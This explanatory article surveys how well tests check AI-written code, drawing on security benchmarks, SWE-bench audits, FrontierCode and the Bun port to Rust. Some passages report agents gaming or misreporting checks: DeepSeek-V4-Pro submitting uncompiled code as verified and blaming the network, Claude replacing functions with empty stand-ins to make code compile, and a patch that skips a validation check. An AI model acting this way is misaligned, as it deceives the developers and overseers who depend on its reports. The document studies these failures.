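For each vulnerability, Wu and colleagues removed the code that contained it and asked an agent to write the missing code. They did this at three sizes, for 450 tasks in total. At the smallest size, the agent fills in one or more missing functions, about 155 lines on average. At the next, it rewrites whole files, about 1,800 lines, and at the largest it rebuilds much or all of the project's source code, about 4,100 lines.

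The agent receives a description of what the missing code should do, which must be true of both the vulnerable version and the repaired one. Wu and colleagues had one AI agent draft these descriptions without seeing the official fix. A second agent, which did see it, removed any clause that revealed the fix or required the original flaw. Five security experts then checked the result.

The task description never mentions security because the benchmark imitates a user who explains what the software should do and leaves the rest to the agent. A hint about the vulnerability would change what the benchmark measures. A program can therefore satisfy the whole description and still contain the vulnerability, and it would pass even a perfect set of functional tests written from that description.

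The security tests run a harmless version of the attack on the finished program and check whether the attack succeeds. Wu and colleagues also checked the tests. The original, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the repaired code had to pass both. When they pasted the text of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, that version still had to fail. These checks rule out tests that a comment alone could satisfy, but they can't guarantee that the tests would catch every variation of an attack.

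### How six agents did

Six agents attempted each task once, without internet access and at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows the share of tasks they completed, the share they completed securely, and the share of working programs that were secure.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
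| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

For Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ability to write working code was a poor guide to security. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks but produced the fewest secure solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than the other models, but its working programs were as likely to be secure as GLM-5.3's.

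Of Claude Fable 5's 450 programs, 113 (25.1%) were both working and secure. Of the other 337, 297 passed all the functional tests, a false-pass rate of 88%. Among all the programs that passed, only 27.6% were both working and secure, and nearly all of the increase from 25.1% came from excluding programs that didn't work.

These percentages don't measure how often everyday code is insecure, because every task involves a mistake that real developers had already made, and for the public vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues preferred those with long fixes in large projects. The benchmark shows that agents often repeat people's mistakes when they write the same code from scratch, but it can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original human code fails every security test by design. Wu and colleagues' experts examined 20 failures per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol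 sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions, which may have biased the results in its favor. It placed third, so there is no sign that this helped it. Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, so the model's score slightly understates its ability.

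The type of flaw mattered more than the choice of model. The next table combines all six models.

| Type of flaw | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 91.7% | 18.3% |
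| Missing checks and limits on input | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Making the server fetch a forbidden address or file | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents produce secure code mainly as a side effect of writing it carefully. In one task, the agent had to restore part of libheif, a library that reads image files. The original code took the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty, so a damaged image could crash the program. Five of the six agents wrote the check, as a careful programmer would for any list. GPT-5.6-Sol left it out, and the program crashed under attack. (A machine-checked proof of memory safety can rule out this kind of error altogether.)

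Secure and insecure code sometimes differ in a single choice. In another task, the program had to run a system command using values that users had stored. Four agents passed the values as a list of separate items, so the operating system treated them only as data. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the values into one line of text and gave it to the command interpreter, which would run any extra command hidden in a value. Both approaches compiled and passed all 12 functional tests.

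An agent can test its work thoroughly and still miss a security flaw, as happened in a task about importing settings from YAML, a text format for structured data. By default, the Java library that reads YAML creates whatever kind of object the file specifies, so a hostile file can create objects that do damage. The library's safe mode prevents this, but Kimi-K3 used the default mode. It wrote 33 checks of its own and even found and fixed a problem with corrupted archives. However, all its checks used files that an honest user might supply, and the program failed all four security tests.

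DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code for the same task called a Java method that doesn't exist. When the build failed, the model attributed this to the lack of a network connection and submitted the file as verified. Compiling the file would have exposed the invented method, as Willison would expect. But the code also used the unsafe default mode, so correcting the method name would have produced a working program with a security hole. This case supports Krycho's view that a visible error is a reason to suspect hidden ones.

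Taking more steps didn't help much. Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks securely and took the fewest steps, while three of the other models took about twice as many. Larger tasks were harder to complete, but the code was no less likely to be secure. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of tasks it completed securely rose from 20.0% for single functions to 30.7% for the largest pieces of code. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the original flaw, whereas an agent that designs the whole module has more freedom to avoid it.

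The best model was also inconsistent, handling the same vulnerability securely at all three sizes in only 12% of cases. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced secure code, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first one's code would help. It might, but reaching 44% would require choosing a secure program whenever one of the six was secure, and a developer without a security test wouldn't know which to choose.

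### Whether newer models are safer

The Bochum study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, also from October 2026, measured change over time. It covers 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions of each family's main model and smaller models where they exist. The oldest include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newest include GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, which made 380,800 programs. The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark that runs every program on ordinary and hostile inputs. The prompts, like those of LSCBench, did not ask for secure code.

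In every family the Bochum study tested, the newest main model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues had concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer, and that the open-weight Llama models in particular had stagnated. The Bochum results contradict both conclusions for these families. All five of the open-weight families improved, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

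Every model family still produced some programs that worked but were insecure. Among the newest main models, the share of these programs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share had started at about 30%.

The gap can be misleading on its own, because a model that writes no working code has no gap. From Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap narrowed only slightly, from about 31% to 28% of all programs, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell from about 44% to 30%, a substantial improvement for a developer who only uses code that works.

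The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference between this steady progress and Veracode's flat results up to July 2026. Models already did well on two of Veracode's four types and made no progress on log injection, so the average could hardly change. The Bochum tasks cover 31 types, and many of those improved. Averages also hide large differences between models. OpenAI's newest main model eliminated cross-site scripting in the Bochum tests, while every working program by the newest Qwen models still had it.

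Newer model versions also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. One task called for a program that searches a text for whatever the user enters. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the user's entry as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. Regular expressions allow more powerful searches, but a user can enter one that takes so long to match that the program stops responding. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they switch models.

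GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure 13% of the time in the Bochum study and 64% of the time in LSCBench, so how safe the same model looks can depend heavily on the test.

The results differ for several reasons. CWEval tasks require only about ten lines of code, which makes the risky operation easy to see, whereas an LSCBench agent has to notice the risk inside a large project. For example, all the Bochum families improved at preventing a server from fetching forbidden addresses, but the agents in LSCBench almost never prevented it. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so they may have seen its tasks in training, which would make the Bochum results too favourable. LSCBench selects difficult cases, which makes its results too unfavourable. Results for a typical project would probably fall somewhere between the two, but neither study can show where.

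### Whether silence about security makes the tests unfair

Veracode, LSCBench and the Bochum study all leave security out of the prompt. The usual answer to the objection that models shouldn't be faulted for omitting something nobody requested is that real users don't request it either. Many don't know which dangers to mention, and in one study developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about it. A customer who orders an archive importer would also expect it not to overwrite the website, even if the order doesn't say so.

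That answer works well for the importer, because no reasonable user wants the insecure behaviour. It works less well when security depends on a rule that only the user knows. One LSCBench task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. The missing function fetches a file from a location that a LocalAI user supplies, possibly on the server itself. The repaired version refuses to read anything outside the folder where LocalAI keeps its models. All six agents wrote functions that would read any file on the server.

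The description did not say which files users were allowed to see. A careful programmer might have asked, but Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools that let agents ask a person questions. The task was still possible, since an agent could have chosen a cautious rule, but failing it is weaker evidence of poor programming than building a command from a stranger's text.

The scores stay low even without such tasks. Across all six models, 21.3% of attempts were both working and secure. Leaving out the two worst types in the table, forbidden addresses and private information, raises this to 23.5%, and leaving out access control and missing input checks as well raises it only to 26.3%. The remaining tasks concern memory errors, commands, file paths and unsafe loading, where the secure choice seldom depends on the user's private intentions.

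To test the objection, Wu and colleagues reran four of the models on all 450 tasks, adding one sentence to each prompt to ask for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder | Works, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 91.8% |
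| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 70.4% |

The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score and helped two other models almost as much. These three models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't without the reminder. To that extent, the critics are right that the main results, which measure what models do by default, understate what they can do. Developers should include the reminder, because the share of programs that worked changed by less than four points for every model, so the extra security came with little or no loss of function.

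Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were insecure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models still lack knowledge of secure programming. That may explain the failures with memory errors and file paths, where the three responsive models still failed about half the time. It is less convincing for private information and forbidden addresses, where scores stayed near the bottom. A general request for security doesn't specify which information is private.

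If the LocalAI description had been more specific and said "read only files in the models folder", the rule would have been part of the specification, and an ordinary functional test could have checked it. But somebody would have had to think of the rule first. None of the three benchmarks measured how much such instructions help. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to repeat their study with prompts that ask for secure code.

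Libraries can supply some of these rules so that neither the user nor the model has to. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared programs that check a signed token, a piece of data that proves who a user is. A secure program must specify in advance which signature method it accepts. Python's library gives an immediate error if a program tries to read a token without naming a method. Only 4% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with 73% in Go, where programs accepted any method of the same general kind.

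Python programs that loaded YAML files were insecure more often than JavaScript ones. The prompt for the Python task imported an unsafe loader, most models used it, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. In JavaScript, the loader was safe by default, and none of the working programs were insecure. In both comparisons, the models mostly did whatever the library or the prompt made easiest. A formal check can therefore remove a security flaw as effectively as it removes a syntax error, but only if the library's designers make the insecure version fail.

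## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

When a model repairs a bug in an existing program, the developers have often already written tests. Passing tests that the model neither wrote nor saw should be better evidence that the repair is correct than compiling successfully. How much better depends on which mistakes the developers had in mind when they wrote the tests.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

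SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of such repairs. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a code change submitted for review) that resolved it. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark kept only pull requests that the project had accepted and that also changed the project's tests. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to that code.

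OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench grades patches. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check whether the patch has broken something else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Developers of new models then routinely reported their scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified.

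The new tests in a pull request check one fix, and whoever wrote them had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but accept superficially correct results. For example, a leap-year test that checks only 2023 and 2024 would pass code that treats every fourth year as a leap year.

Researchers knew about this weakness before SWE-bench. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval's short Python problems about 80-fold and showed that wrong programs had been passing the original tests. Iyengar's comparison of test suites for the same problems later confirmed this.

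### A patch that switches off the check

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy has a mode, `evaluate(False)`, in which it leaves expressions as they are instead of working them out. A user reported that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 in this mode failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither number is imaginary. In simplified form, the error came from this check:

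```python
for a in coords:
    if im(a):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

`im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number it is zero, which Python treats as false, so nothing happens. But when evaluation is off, `im(a)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is.

A coding agent called CodeStory put a condition in front of the check:

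```python
if evaluate:
    for a in coords:
        if im(a):
            raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

When evaluation was off, the old code refused every numerical point. The patch makes the program skip the check in this mode, so the user's example now works. The patch passed every test that SWE-bench ran, but the program now accepts every numerical point in this mode, including ones the library is supposed to refuse, such as `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1.

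SymPy's developers had instead changed the condition to ask whether the imaginary part is zero:

```python
for a in coords:
    if im(a).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

This version accepts the user's point and rejects the imaginary one. A single test with an imaginary coordinate would have distinguished the two patches, but the issue was only about a point that SymPy wrongly rejected, so there was little to prompt a test for a point it should reject.

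### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches from three agents and began by running all of each project's existing tests. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed.

Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for subtler mistakes. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tool found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behavior isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The estimate counts only the certain cases, so the true share could be much higher.

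The undecided cases also show a limit that better tests can't remove. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the issues are vague. If nobody has said what a program should do with an unusual input, a test for that input can only enforce what the original developer happened to choose.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also had a model write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where the agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in two lists, but the original test covered only the case where both lists had gaps. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and stopped with an error if the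 lists then differed in length, so it failed when only one list had a gap.

UTBoost also exposed mistakes in the parser that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log. The parser could misread a result that ran over two lines. For one task, it had recorded the remark "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected parser, another 79 passing patches in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong.

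SWE-ABS, the most aggressive of these audits, had a model write deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the existing tests, and rejected 2,184. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. The table compares the audits of SWE-bench Verified.

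| How the auditors looked for mistakes | Passing patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's extra tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All of each project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff, then inspection of a sample | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 doubtful tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The first and last rows cover the same patches, so the share of "wrong" patches depends heavily on how hard the auditors looked, and also on whether their new tests were fair. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, some new tests required details specific to the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before counting. The 53 tasks, about a tenth of the total, accounted for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or nearly a quarter.

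Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the patches that passed the tests don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong, although a developer could reasonably assume that a password is already text.

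*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some idea of how often such verdicts are mistaken. In an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, language models flagged passing patches as wrong and gave, for each, an input on which it failed. Two people then judged 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. If SWE-ABS's verdicts were mistaken at the same rate, its 19.8% would fall to between 13% and 16%. An earlier manual check, described in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found a similar rate: 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 passed despite being wrong. So for the agents of 2024 and 2025, probably between a tenth and a fifth of the passing patches were wrong.

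Passing the tests is much better evidence than compiling, but it is far from a guarantee. If the SWE-ABS verdicts are right, the leading agent wrote 189 wrong patches, and 83 of them passed the original tests, a false-pass rate of 44%. On these figures, passing the tests raised the chance that one of the agent's patches was right from 62% to 79%.

### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its main complaint about the tests was that they rejected correct patches, not that they accepted wrong ones. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The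 engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, take account of type declarations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so they fail for any solution that gives its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests required work that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy pull request had fixed three problems. The task described only one, but the tests covered all three.

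The flawed 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model could honestly score at most about 84%. In their review of patch correctness, Wu and colleagues caution that OpenAI selected the audited tasks because a model kept failing them, so the audit can't show how common such flaws are in the other 362.

OpenAI's other reason was that the models had seen the answers, since the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The two problems also interact. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Remembering the release notes could therefore help a model pass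 a task it would have failed by reasoning correctly from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Reviewers found that some tests were too strict and others accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers named the second problem as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. SWE-ABS had found the same weakness in a sample of 150 Pro tasks, where its new tests lowered the average score by 16.5 points.

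Wrong programs that pass the tests harm a developer who uses the code much more than correct programs that fail them. Suppose a model writes a correct program 60% of the time, and the tests accept one in twenty of its wrong programs. About 97% of the programs that pass are then correct. If the tests also reject a third of the correct programs, that figure only falls to 95%, but the model's pass rate drops from 62% to 42%, which would badly mislead anyone comparing models.

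### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into its code, look at more than test results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and didn't tell the reviewers who had written each patch.

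The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and scales the models' results accordingly. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' patches was on average 24 percentage points lower than the patches' test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' patches that pass the tests.

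One half is an upper limit on the share of passing patches that behaved wrongly, because maintainers rejected some patches only for quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. The audits' range of a tenth to a fifth is well below that limit. Using the main reason maintainers gave for each rejection, METR separates these patches from those that fail to fix the issue or contain bugs and those that break other code. All three kinds occurred, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were about quality alone, whereas the earlier model's patches had failed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

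The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments. METR says its results don't show a limit on what the models can do. It also had the maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. That is far below the rate in OpenAI's audit, presumably because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 kept failing.

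FrontierCode is a benchmark that scores patches using maintainers' judgement as well as tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published it in June 2026. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing both tests and a list of other requirements. Some requirements are "blockers", which means a maintainer would refuse a patch that didn't meet them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a score for quality.

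A blocker can concern design alone. One task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that would print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move. The patch failed, so a zero in FrontierCode can mean that the program doesn't work, or that it works but would be awkward to maintain.

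Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements than the previous version. The table shows how six models did on both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
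| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are quality scores, not shares of acceptable patches. Since no patch can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker, and the real share is probably higher.

Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't learn the answers. Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" and the older *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

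### The port of Bun

Some projects have far better tests than SWE-bench. One is Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to decide when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in those decisions kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate the whole program into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took eleven days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

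Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript for the old version. The tests run Bun from the outside, so they didn't have to change when Bun's own language did. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons, and nearly as many tests ran on macOS and Windows. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all three systems. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and he checked by hand that they were running.

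Besides the tests, two further copies of Claude compared the translation of each file with the original and looked for reasons to reject it, and Sumner read a good deal of the code himself. The compiler found about 16,000 errors at one stage, but it could not replace the tests. When the task was to make every part compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop it. In the first full test run after the program compiled and started, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

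By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 defects that the old version didn't have, and the team had fixed them all. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Zig's `assert(...)` always runs the expression inside the brackets. Rust's `debug_assert!(...)` runs it in the debugging version, but the compiler removes it from the version that users get. One such expression also added a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to refresh web pages. The translation was grammatical and correctly typed, matched the original almost word for word, and worked in the debugging version. The released version stopped adding the file, and some pages broke.

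Another defect came from a provisional value of 64 that Claude had left in place of 2,048 in the code that stores long file names. The smaller value lowered the number of names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test used enough names to reach the new limit, but some real projects did.

After the merge, the team ran eleven rounds of automated security review and began continuously testing Bun's parsers with generated input. About 100 billion of these test runs led to around 15 more fixes. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the last Zig release. That is a credit to the port, but it also shows that a test suite with more than a million comparisons had missed at least that many bugs in the program it was written for.

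This is the project's own account, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Other evidence confirms that the new code is in wide use. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June. Willison (2026) searched his copy of that tool in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Prisma, a database company, tested the port for the memory leaks and connection failures it had seen in the old version and found neither.

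Bun's developers could test this much because they were replacing an existing program. The old version showed what the new one should do in almost every case, including many that no document covered, and Claude could consult it line by line. For the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues couldn't judge, the only reference was one developer's choice. A team that asks a model for a new feature usually lacks a reference like Bun's too, so somebody has to decide what the feature should do before any test can check it.

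## Tests written or changed by the model that writes the code

A coding agent that builds a new feature often writes the tests for it too. It can take the expected results from a description of what the code should do, or work them out from the code itself. If it uses the code, the tests will pass even where the code is wrong.

Suppose a model has written the leap-year function that returns `year % 4 == 0`, and then adds a test for century years:

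```python
def test_century_years():
    assert is_leap(1900)
    assert is_leap(2000)
```

The test passes because it contains the same mistake about 1900 as the function. This is worse than having no test for 1900, because it looks as if somebody decided that 1900 should count as a leap year. A developer who later adds the century rule will see the test fail and will have to find out whether the new code or the old test is wrong.

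Common test-writing tools encourage this mistake. They give the model the code, run each test it writes, send failures back for repair and keep only the tests that pass. If the model had correctly written that 1900 is not a leap year, the test would have failed, and the tool would have sent it back for repair or discarded it.

### How often generated tests lock in a bug

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this on 145 past pull requests from three Python projects. They planted small faults in the changed code, such as a reversed comparison, and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the original. The table shows the results of running each test on both versions.

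| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it locks the fault in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails only on the faulty code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings. The generated test passed only if the function raised that error.

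A tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests it would have kept, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas treated the faulty behavior as correct.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed these tests through later pull requests, and at the end 83 to 91% of them still passed only on the faulty code. This result is less surprising because the researchers put the same fault back into every later version, so a test was likely to keep working unless somebody rewrote the code around it. A more worrying result is that the projects' own later tests would have exposed the fault in only 36% of cases in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

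The faults in that study were artificial. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used mistakes that models had made. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python problems. For each problem, the researchers kept at most one wrong solution, the one that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests that models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of these faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

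These detection rates imply false-pass rates of 86% and 75%. If 60% of a model's programs are correct and the tests never reject a correct program, passing them raises the chance that a program is correct from 60% to only 64% or 67%. The true gain is probably larger, because the study deliberately left out the easiest faults. But even the independent tests missed most of the faults it included.

### What coverage and mutation scores measure

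Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Only one line of the leap-year function computes anything, so a single test for 2023 gives full coverage. A test that called the function and ignored the result would also give full coverage.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool introduces small faults into the program, one at a time, and the mutation score is the share of these altered programs, or "mutants", that make at least one test fail. Tests for 2023 and 2024 detect a change from `% 4` to `% 5` because the altered function no longer counts 2024 as a leap year. They miss a change to `% 2`, which still gives false for 2023 and true for 2024, but a test for 2022 would detect it.

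A mutation score is still calculated as if the original program were correct. If the software inserted the correct century rule into the faulty function, the test for 1900 would fail, and that would count as a detected fault. Tests that lock in a bug can therefore score 100% on both measures.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, checked how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether tests detect real bugs. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, using both the buggy and the repaired version of each method. When the models worked from the repaired code, both measures gave some indication of which models wrote better tests. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage did not reliably predict whether their tests would expose the bug. Mutation testing could not be used on those tests because it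 starts from tests that all pass, which excludes any test that has found the bug.

Coverage also doesn't show which inputs a test leaves out, because an ordinary input may run the same line as an unusual one, and the line counts as covered either way. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for complex Java functions. Where a function could receive a negative number, the tests included one in only 23.8% of cases. They included empty inputs in 38.8% of cases and missing values in 34.8%, but true-or-false inputs in over 93%. Code for handling errors was the least tested, with a score of 0.10 out of 1. Human testers also favour ordinary inputs, as Shi and colleagues point out, so a person who checks only the coverage figure may not notice the gap.

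### Tests written from the specification or by another model

It helps to take the expected answers from the specification, preferably before any code exists, as the rise from 14% to 25% shows. But models often get the answers wrong even then. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had both a written specification and inputs known to trigger the fault, yet their tests caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code. Since the models already had the right inputs, wrong expected answers must have been a large part of the problem.

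*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) is more encouraging. Five open models wrote expected answers for ten real bugs in a Java library, working from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code. Their answers agreed with the requirement more than with the faulty program. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its repair, so it described the behaviour the bug affected. A developer who doesn't yet know about the bug may not think to specify that behaviour.

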